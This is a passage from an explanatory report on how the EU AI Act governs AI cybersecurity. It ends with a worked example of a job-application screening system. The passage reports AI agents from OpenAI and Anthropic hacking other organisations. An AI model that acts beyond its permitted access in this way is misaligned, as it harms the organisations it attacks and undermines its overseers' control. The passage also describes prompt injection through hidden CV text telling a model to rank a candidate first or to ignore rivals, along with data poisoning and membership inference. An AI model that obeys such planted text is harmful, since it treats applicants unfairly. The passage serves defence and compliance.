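A certificate applies only to what the evaluators examined. If they tested the login system and encryption of a medical imaging product, the certificate does not show that the imaging model is free of backdoors. A certificate that covered the model would have to state which attacks the evaluators tried, and the provider might need a new evaluation after retraining. Certificates are therefore likely to be less useful for AI-specific attacks than a standard written for Article 15, at least until a certification scheme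 tests for those attacks.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

For most systems listed in Annex III, including those used in education and employment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It examines its own documentation and declares that the system complies. No outside body has to examine the system's defences before it goes on sale, though an authority may do so later.

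Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may either assess itself or use a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. If the necessary standards don't exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body unless it can rely on common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission may adopt in place of a standard. If the cybersecurity standard is late, biometric providers would therefore lose the option of assessing themselves as well as the presumption of conformity.

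Annex I systems follow the procedure in the relevant product law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), manufacturers of products with high-risk AI keep this option only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity.

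When a product takes the Cyber Resilience Act route, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the requirements of both laws. But for certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical", that act's stricter procedure applies to the security requirements. The manufacturer of such a product can't rely on the AI Act's self-assessment option to avoid an outside security check.

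Outside assessment has clear advantages for security. A provider that writes its own tests chooses the assumed attacker, the threshold and the number of attempts, and has a commercial reason to make the tests easy to pass. An outside assessor can ask why the tests assumed a weak attacker. The exception for techniques that are not reasonably attainable makes outside assessment more important, because under self-assessment the first person to question a provider's reliance on it may be an official investigating an incident.

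An outside assessor can't find everything either, especially a well-hidden backdoor. Assessors also need expertise in both AI and the product. The July 2026 amendment partly addresses this need by listing the types of AI technology for which authorities can approve a notified body. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

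## Who must act before and after deployment

The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for the whole system, including any model trained by someone else. For example, a software company might sell universities an exam-grading tool built on a language model it rents from a large developer. If students can raise their grades with hidden text, the authorities will hold the software company responsible, even though it can't see the model's weights or retrain it. The company controls the model's input and how its output is used, but depends on the developer for the rest.

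### When a deployer becomes a provider

Roles can change after the sale. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
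- It changes the intended purpose of another system, which thereby becomes high-risk.

An organisation can easily change an AI system's purpose by accident. A university that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to grade exams probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it wrote no code. It then has to test the system against attacks and assess whether it complies with the Act.

Connecting an agent to an outgoing email account could count as a substantial modification, because an injected instruction could then make the agent email data out. Fine-tuning on the deployer's own records could also count, since outsiders might then extract those records. If the provider assessed such changes in advance, the deployer does not become a provider by making them. Providers should therefore state which tools and data deployers may add.

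The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could be enough, which would leave the university with a provider's duties and no right to assistance under this rule.

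### What a provider can demand from suppliers

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the agreement is meant to let providers rely on third-party inputs and still meet their own obligations. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplied items. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that negotiators wanted to extend the requirement to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable.

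The Act doesn't list what to ask for. These terms would address the three main attacks:

| Attack | Useful terms in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Records of where the data came from and when; hashes of delivered files; a warning if the supplier later finds poisoned data |
| Model inversion | Whether the training data included personal data; results of membership inference and extraction tests; the value of ε, if the supplier used differential privacy |
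| Prompt injection | Attack success rates, with the attacker's skill and number of attempts; notice before the supplier changes the model or its safeguards |

Customers need notice of changes because a supplier can alter a rented model overnight, for example by adding a filter like the one that weakened Claude Fable 5.1's protection against prompt injection. A customer who tested the product before such a change would be relying on outdated results.

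A small company can't dictate terms to a large developer, and the AI Office's model contract terms, if it publishes any, will be voluntary. The supplier may also claim that the information is a trade secret. Article 25 expressly protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, although a recital says that suppliers need not compromise their secrets. A provider that gets too little information about a general-purpose model can turn to the AI Office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on such models. If the supplier still refuses, the provider must comply with Article 15 anyway and may have to choose another model.

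Free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the agreement, but general-purpose models are not, even if the developer publishes the weights. It is unclear how a developer can make an agreement with people who download its model, since it usually doesn't know who they are. The developer could publish standard terms and test results with the weights. The provider has to do its own checks on exempt components, such as a free software library that connects the model to other programs.

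### Extra duties for the most capable models

Additional rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, a model can enter this class by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

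Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four extra duties under Article 55: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and maintaining adequate cybersecurity. Evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The cybersecurity duty covers the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the servers that hold the weights.

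Adversarial testing has a narrower purpose under Article 55 than under Article 15. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* ties it to "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page limits these to risks that are specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and have a significant impact on the EU market. A developer therefore has to test whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, but not necessarily whether hidden text can raise an exam grade.

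The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. Prompt injection may not fit that definition, because small models are vulnerable to it too. One could argue that it is still a systemic risk, because a single vulnerable model can expose thousands of products. The argument is stronger for a model that can break into computers, because an injected instruction could let an attacker use that ability.

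### Whether the Code of Practice covers more than theft

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework for managing systemic risks, evaluate their models, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and report the results to the AI Office. They must all consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

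The chapter's security commitment mainly addresses theft. It aims to prevent unauthorised release of a model, unauthorised access to it and theft of its weights. Signatories name the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. They restrict access to the weights, vet staff who could obtain them and have their defences tested. They keep these protections in place until they delete the weights or publish them for download.

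Signatories need not apply the security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes the commitment's emphasis on theft clearer. It makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but not for poisoning or prompt injection, which can harm a weaker model's users just as badly.

The chapter's measures against insiders also include checking training data for signs of tampering, and its safety measures must withstand jailbreaking and attempts to remove safeguards by fine-tuning. A developer that follows these measures will probably stop some poisoning and some direct injection. The chapter covers indirect injection mainly when it could lead to one of the systemic risks.

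The companies that build on the model are therefore largely responsible for defending against poisoning and injection, at least when the damage is confined to one product. The exam-grading company can't treat its supplier's signature on the Code as evidence that hidden text won't change grades. It has to test that itself or get relevant test results through the written agreement.

### The AI Office's powers and first cases

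The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In September, a Commission spokesman said the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody could recall every downloaded copy of a model's weights.

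The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In the most prominent case, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating. In November the Commission sent the companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI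 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal probes could open that month.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in this case. The exclusion for research and testing before release favours the companies, but Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. A company already selling a model with systemic risk has Article 55 duties for that model, so the Act's reach may depend largely on whether the agents ran on that model or on an unreleased one.

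The Commission may also struggle to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter summarised by Uuk argues that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

The AI Office has further powers over the AI systems it supervises, chiefly those developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. It can inspect premises, order access to a system, require a company to preserve data, and make a company's promises legally binding. The exam-grading company would answer to a national authority instead, because it rents its model. These authorities have been slow to start work. The deadline for member states to tell the Commission their single point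 of contact was August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing.

### Logs and monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, but the Act does not expressly require logs to include the full text that a model read. A log entry might record only that the system opened an exam paper and gave it 82 points. If the university has deleted the paper, an investigator won't be able to find a prompt injection hidden in it. Fuller logs would contain more personal data, which the provider or deployer would have to justify keeping and protect from attackers.

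Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it operates. If they have reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authority and stop using it. For example, a university can't ignore a lecturer who finds hidden instructions in an exam that its grading tool scored highly, though it need not reverse-engineer the tool.

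Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check that the system still complies, including with Article 15. The provider therefore cannot just wait for complaints, and should rerun its attack tests when new attacks appear.

Checking a random sample of results is unlikely to reveal rare attacks. Suppose attackers corrupt 10 of the 100,000 decisions that a system makes in a year, and staff recheck a random 1%. The chance that they examine even one corrupted decision is about

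1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

They would do better to look for signs of particular attacks, such as instructions in uploaded documents or long series of similar queries. The European Union's July 2026 amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template.

### Which successful attacks a provider must report

Providers must report "serious incidents" to the authorities under Article 73. The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 themselves, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so in practice neither article seems to impose any duties yet. The definition, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

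- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider has to report a successful attack under Article 73 only if it leads to one of the listed harms. If a bank finds a backdoor in its credit model before anyone uses the trigger, the provider has nothing to report, even though the attacker has poisoned the model. The same applies if an injected instruction makes an agent draft a false payment and a clerk rejects it. The authorities won't learn of such near misses through Article 73, though another provider might have the same weakness.

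Indirect harm does count. If someone alters a scan, the system misses a tumour and a doctor therefore gives the wrong treatment, the system has contributed to the injury. The draft guidance asks whether the harm would have occurred without the malfunction. (Most medical devices have their own rules, described below.)

Model inversion is harder to classify. Reconstructing a patient's data may breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But the draft guidance would require reports only when an infringement interferes significantly with such rights on a large scale, so reconstructing one patient's data would probably not require a report. The guidance also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but a model under this attack may be answering as usual. The study *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's threshold for seriousness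 as vague.

Even without a serious incident, Article 20 requires a provider to investigate and inform the authorities if it learns that its system poses an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The backdoor in the credit model could meet that test if copies are still in use. The case for notification is much weaker if nobody used the backdoor and the provider has removed it from every copy.

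According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates are:

| Incident | Deadline after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
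| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's reporting duties. An incomplete first report is allowed.

The provider must then investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This can conflict with stopping an attack, because retraining a poisoned model or deleting a malicious document removes the vulnerability but may also destroy evidence. The provider does not have to wait for the authorities' permission, so it can save a copy of the model, logs and documents, inform the authorities, and then begin the repair.

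Developers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under Article 55 instead. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and based it on the Code of Practice. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, and asks for a first report within five days. A signatory would therefore report stolen weights even if nobody had yet used them to cause harm.

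### Reporting under other laws

Security and data protection laws often require a report when Article 73 does not. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The NIS2 Directive covers operators in sectors such as energy, health care and central government.

| Law | Who reports | What must have happened | Deadlines |
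|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | A listed harm | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or there is a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later |
| NIS2 Directive | Operator of the service | An incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
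| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data | A personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |

Suppose a national benefits agency uses an AI agent to check claims. Hidden text in one claimant's attachment makes the agent email 200 other people's files to an outside address, and the agency notices within an hour. Nobody dies or loses property, and 200 files may be too few to count as a large-scale interference with fundamental rights, so the provider may not have to report the incident under Article 73.

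The agency would almost certainly have to notify the data protection authority, since benefit files contain sensitive details. If the agent is a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, its manufacturer would have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. The NIS2 Directive could require the agency to file another report. Several public bodies would then know about the attack, but the one that supervises AI might not.

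It is unclear how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to repeated prompt injection. A language model's inability to separate instructions from data fits the Act's broad definition of a vulnerability, but attackers may exploit it every day with different wording. Reporting each successful attack would be of little use, and reporting the whole weakness only once would hide new methods. A sensible manufacturer would report when an attack takes a new route, such as an unchecked tool. With model inversion, an organisation may fail to report a breach under the GDPR because it mistakes the attack for normal use.

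For some AI systems, another law largely replaces Article 73. Providers of medical devices, and of Annex III systems already covered by equivalent reporting duties elsewhere, have to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. If a poisoned medical model causes a patient's death, the provider therefore reports it under the medical device rules. The draft guidance does not yet explain how Article 73 overlaps with the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.

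### Fines

The maximum fine is normally the higher of a fixed amount and a share of worldwide annual turnover. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists the highest level, for prohibited practices, as €35 million or 7%.

| Breach of the AI Act | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, including Article 15 | €15 million or 3% |
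| A supplier's duties under Article 25(2) and (4) | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, 3% is €60 million. The maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000 for weak protection against attacks. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except for fines over prohibited practices. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

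The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies whose systems it supervises, for example if they refuse an inspection or ignore an order to fix a system. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 a day for the company with €2 billion in annual turnover.

The penalty for failing to report a serious incident depends on who supervises the system. The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of turnover for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. National authorities can fine up to the same percentage for a list of breaches that doesn't include Article 73, the reporting duty. They can fine a provider that has no reporting procedure, because its quality management system must include one, but the fine for a single missed report may depend on national law. The maximum fine for a missed report is €15 million or 2.5% of turnover under the Cyber Resilience Act and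 €10 million or 2% under the GDPR.

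## A worked example: a system that screens job applications

In 2025 a British recruiter turned all the text in a CV black and found a line, previously white, that instructed ChatGPT to praise the candidate. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports this case and several others. One graduate got a single interview from about 60 applications with her normal CV, and six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. These anecdotes are weak evidence that the trick works, because people who tried it and failed have less reason to talk about it. Max Leaming of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup told The Independent that the odds of getting past modern screening software were now "incredibly slim", though a firm that screens CVs has a reason to discourage applicants from trying.

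Controlled experiments show that the trick can work on an unprotected model. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two older models rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job. One CV contained a sentence telling the model to rank it first. When all ten candidates had equal experience, the sentence raised that CV's rank in 60% of rounds with GPT-4o-mini and 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2. In another pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. With DeepSeek, the sentence moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places on average. There were only four other less experienced candidates to pass, so it must also have passed two or three of the more experienced ones. The advantage disappeared when most applicants used the trick.

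Real applicants who hide text in their CVs mostly hide keywords, not instructions to the AI. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. More than 90% of the CVs with hidden text contained only keywords, such as lists of skills, which applicants were already hiding in 2019 to fool ordinary search software. Hidden instructions appeared in only about 0.04% of CVs in one dataset and 0.11% in the other. The share of CVs with any hidden text peaked in 2024 and then fell. The study did not test whether hidden text changed applicants' chances. ManpowerGroup reports hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, so rates may vary widely between employers.

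### The firm and its safeguards

Suppose a logistics company in the EU receives 20,000 applications a year, about 100 for each of 200 vacancies, and invites five people per vacancy to an interview. It buys a language model that it can run on its own servers and fine-tunes it on 50,000 past applications and the recruiters' decisions on them. The system goes into service in January 2028, a month after the duties for Annex III systems begin. (The company and all figures about it are invented.)

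The company is both provider and deployer. Under the amended AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", so a company that builds a system only for its own recruiters still has a provider's duties.

The company chooses one main measure for each stage:

| Stage | Asset | Likeliest attacker | Measure | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Fair scores for all applicants | An applicant | The model reads one CV at a time and has no tools | Threat analysis, description of the design |
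| Data collection | Past applications and decisions | Past applicants who hid text | Compare the text in each file with the visible page | Source, date, hash and result of the check for each file |
| Training | The model's weights | Someone who tampered with the bought model | Check the supplier's hash before training | Hash, model version, supplier agreement |
| Testing | Reliable test results | Applicants with attacks the testers didn't try | 300 injection tests by outside testers | Threshold set in advance, attacks used, all results |
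| Deployment | The live ranking | An applicant | Give the model only text that is visible on the page | Page image, extracted text, exact score, software versions |
| Monitoring | Interview invitations | Applicants who copy a successful trick | A second recruiter reads invited candidates' CVs without seeing the scores | Disagreements and what the company did about them |
| Retirement | Weights, CVs and logs | Anyone who obtains an old copy | Delete every copy in the inventory | Signed list of deletions |

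CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), has documentation headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and instructions for use. The company can file these records under the same headings so that an official can trace each measure to the threat it addresses.

### From design to training

The model receives one CV and the job description, and gives up to 20 points for each of five criteria. Ordinary code then adds up the points and sorts the candidates. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an applicant could use a malicious CV to discredit rivals, for example by including an instruction to ignore anyone who had worked for a certain company. That instruction would have no effect here, because the model never receives the rivals' CVs in the same input. But applicants can still try to raise their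 own scores.

If the company's past applications resemble those from hireEZ, about 500 of the 50,000 contain hidden text. If an older keyword search favoured these applicants, the training data will link hidden lists of skills with invitations, and the model may learn that link even though the applicants were not trying to poison a future model.

The company can find most of this text cheaply. The faster of the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built looks for tiny letters, text in the colour of its background and text that leaves almost no ink on the page. It then uses a language model to assess whether each suspicious passage looks deliberate. At 1.35 seconds and $0.0001 per CV, checking 50,000 would take about 19 hours and cost $5. About 14% of its alarms were false, often because of decorative text or fragments of watermarks, so the company removes only the flagged passage and keeps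 the rest of the application. The check doesn't reveal false labels, such as those left by a recruiter who favoured friends, because the friends' CVs may look normal.

Before training, the company checks that the model it bought matches the supplier's hash. This check would not catch a backdoor that the supplier overlooked. ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions they don't need. The company doesn't need the model to accept pictures, so it switches that input off. The Star reported that one applicant had hidden more than 120 lines of code in the data of a portrait photo.

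### What 300 tests can show

The outside testers add an injected instruction to 300 CVs and score each CV with and without it. They count an attack as successful if it raises the score by more than ten points out of 100. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) uses the same margin for a similar comparison. None of the 300 attacks succeeds.

By the 3/n rule given earlier, the true success rate is then below about 1% with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the chance that all 300 attacks fail, which is (1 − p)³⁰⁰ if each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

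(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

At any higher rate, a run of 300 failures would happen less than once in 20 such test series. The company assumes that 2% of its applications will carry hidden instructions, so the expected number of successful manipulations per year is at most about

20,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 4

The same method gives limits for other results:

| Tests | Successes | Upper limit on the success rate | Expected successes among 400 attacks |
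|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 6 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Four is an average. If the true rate were 1%, eight or more attacks would succeed in about one year in 20.

The assumption of 2% is cautious. At the rates found in the hireEZ data, only 8 to 23 of the 20,000 applications would carry hidden instructions, and fewer than one would be expected to succeed every four years. But detectors miss some hidden text. Zhang and colleagues read 100 CVs that both their detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but by the same formula, up to about 3% of such CVs could still contain it. A company that planned for 0.1% could therefore greatly underestimate how many applications carry hidden instructions.

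The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 attacks and reworded each one ten times. If all ten versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the company has learned little more than it would from 30 tests. The upper limit is then about 9.5%, or 38 successes a year.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble the attacks that applicants will send. Testers sample from the attacks they know, whereas an applicant can practise on a similar model and submit only what works. Suppose there are 1,000 known wordings and five of them work. A random wording succeeds 0.5% of the time, and there is a 22% chance that 300 random tests will find no success. If somebody then discovers one of the five and posts it on TikTok, and 200 of the 400 applicants who hide instructions copy it, about 200 attacks succeed instead of the expected two.

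Those applicants would also benefit from being rare, because Baxi and colleagues found that prompt injection produced the largest gains when few applicants used it. At a rate of 2%, a vacancy with 100 applicants would have two who use it.

The company therefore runs a separate adaptive test. The testers see the score after each attempt and may rewrite an attack up to 50 times per CV. The company reports the share of CVs for which they succeed, along with the number of attempts allowed, and does not average this figure with the result of the 300 fixed tests. The adaptive test shows how well the system resists applicants who put in that much effort. It gives no reliable forecast for the year either, because nobody knows how many applicants will do so.

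### From deployment to retirement

Once the system is running, software turns each page of a CV into an image and reads the text from that image, so white text, text outside the page and data hidden in a photo file never reach the model. This removes hidden instructions and also hidden keywords, which are much more common than hidden instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100, because most of the hidden text contained no instruction. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 harmless CVs.

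Barach used 104 invented documents to compare filtering with marking the CV as data in the model's input. With filtering, 17% of attacks succeeded, compared with none with marking. The second result was guaranteed, because Barach had programmed the simulated model never to follow text marked as data. The detection results are more informative. Only four of the 72 attacks escaped detection, and all four used visible text. An applicant can avoid a search for hidden text by leaving the instruction visible, but then a recruiter may read it.

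Even when the system reads a CV from an image, it may pick up pale or tiny print that a busy recruiter would not notice. A person reads any CV the system flags, as Barach recommends, because an honest applicant may have used an unusual template.

To monitor the system, the company has a second recruiter read all 1,000 CVs that lead to an interview, without seeing the scores. It checks these rather than a random sample because they include the manipulated CVs that do harm. This should expose an unqualified candidate with a very high score. It's unlikely to expose a small boost that lifts one good candidate just above another, and Baxi and colleagues found that injection works reliably when candidates are similar.

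When the company retires the system, it deletes the weights, CVs and logs listed in its inventory. A copy that an engineer made for a test and never recorded there would remain.

### Keeping evidence or deleting it

The company needs to keep its training data so that it can trace poisoning, but that data consists of people's CVs. ETSI's standard requires an audit trail for datasets throughout their life, and secure deletion of the data when the developer or operator decommissions the system. The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep personal data and gives people the right, in many cases, to have it erased.

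An applicant rejected in 2026 might ask the company in 2028 to delete her CV. The company could delete the file and keep its hash. But if researchers reported in 2029 that applicants had been planting a certain phrase in their CVs, the company could not tell from the hash whether hers contained it.

As a compromise, the company keeps for each CV the hash, the date, the source, the recruiter's decision and any hidden passage it removed, after checking that the passage contains no name or other identifying detail. It deletes the CV itself when the last model trained on it goes out of use, or earlier on a valid request. This preserves most of the evidence of hidden text, but once the company deletes a CV, it can no longer trace a poisoned phrase that was visible on the page. The remaining record may still count as personal data if the company can link it to an applicant, so it needs a time limit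 too.

Backups raise the same problem. The company wants to keep its previous model in case the new one is compromised, but the old weights may retain traces of people whose CVs it has deleted. It keeps one previous version and deletes it after the new model has run for six months. A longer period would help with slow attacks but leave those traces in storage longer.

### Detailed scores or less leakage

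Recruiters can judge a score better if they see how the model arrived at it. An ETSI standard recommends making outputs easy for people to assess, and also checking that outputs don't let users reconstruct the training data. More detail about how the model scored an applicant helps recruiters assess the score, but can make that reconstruction easier.

Membership inference is a serious threat to this system even if it reveals none of a CV's contents, because showing that a CV was in the training data shows that the person once applied to the company. Their current employer might want to know this. The most likely attacker is a curious recruiter or someone using a recruiter's stolen password. If the system shows exact scores, this attacker could submit a person's CV along with slightly altered copies and compare the scores for signs that the model was trained on the original.

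The company therefore shows recruiters one of five bands instead of an exact score, and the CV passages that support the points for each criterion. These passages come from the CV on the screen, so they reveal nothing new about past applicants. They can also expose manipulation, if a passage cited as evidence of experience is actually an instruction to the model. But a language model may cite passages that had little effect on its score, so recruiters shouldn't treat them as a full explanation.

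Bands make the ranking less useful. If the scores are spread evenly, 20 of the 100 applicants for a vacancy fall into the top band, and the recruiters have to read all 20 applications to choose five. With exact scores, they could start with the five highest-scoring applicants. The company accepts the extra reading, partly because manipulation is hardest to notice when it changes scores only slightly.

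The system still records the exact scores in a log that only two auditors can open, since investigators may need them. Applicants don't see their scores. Showing them would make the process more open, but it would also let an attacker apply repeatedly, see which wording raised the score and refine the application accordingly.

### When someone finds a manipulated ranking

In March 2029, a second recruiter can't understand why an applicant with almost no accounting experience is in the top band for an accounting job. The application has a line in very pale grey at the foot of the page, addressed to the screening software. The change log shows that the company updated its text-reading software in September 2028, and the new version recognises fainter print than the old one.

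The company first copies the model, prompts, software and logs as evidence. It then has to find out how many of the roughly 10,000 applications since September were affected. A search of the extracted text finds 26 CVs with sentences addressed to the software. The company rescores each CV without those sentences, using the same versions as before. Nine scores fall by more than ten points. Four of those nine applicants had received invitations, and the company had hired one of them.

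The search may have missed other wordings. If the company read 300 of the remaining CVs and found nothing, up to 1% of them, or about 100 CVs, could still be affected. The company instead rereads all 500 CVs that have led to an invitation since September, because in those cases another applicant may have lost an interview.

ETSI requires a tested recovery plan and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". The company reinstalls the August version of the reading software. Because an older version is not necessarily a good one, it adds pale text to its tests and runs them all again. It also has to check the model, which it had fine-tuned again in January on recent applications. These included some of the manipulated CVs, labelled as successful. A handful of CVs with different wordings probably had little effect, but the previous model is still available, so the company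 returns to it. Recruiters rank candidates by hand until the tests are complete.

The company also considers whether it must report the incident under Article 73. The Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. It also gives discriminatory AI in recruitment as an example of an infringement of fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Four unjustified invitations, with no sign of discrimination, are probably too few to count as large-scale interference with such rights. The answer could change if the investigation showed that hundreds of foreign applicants received low scores because the September update also garbled a CV layout common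 among them. The company records its reasons whether or not it reports the incident.

A data breach notification also seems unnecessary, because the attack did not disclose anyone's personal data. The company does tell the maker of the reading software, whose other customers may have the same problem.

ETSI also recommends helping affected people during and after a security incident, so the company reopens the four selections where the job is still vacant. It can't tell exactly who would have received each invitation, so recruiters reconsider everyone who was in the top band.

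The company asks each of the 26 applicants whose CVs contained the sentences for an explanation before deciding, because someone who used a template or paid for help with a CV may not have known that the line was there. Some recruiters quoted by The Star reject such applicants automatically, while others say some managers admire the ingenuity.
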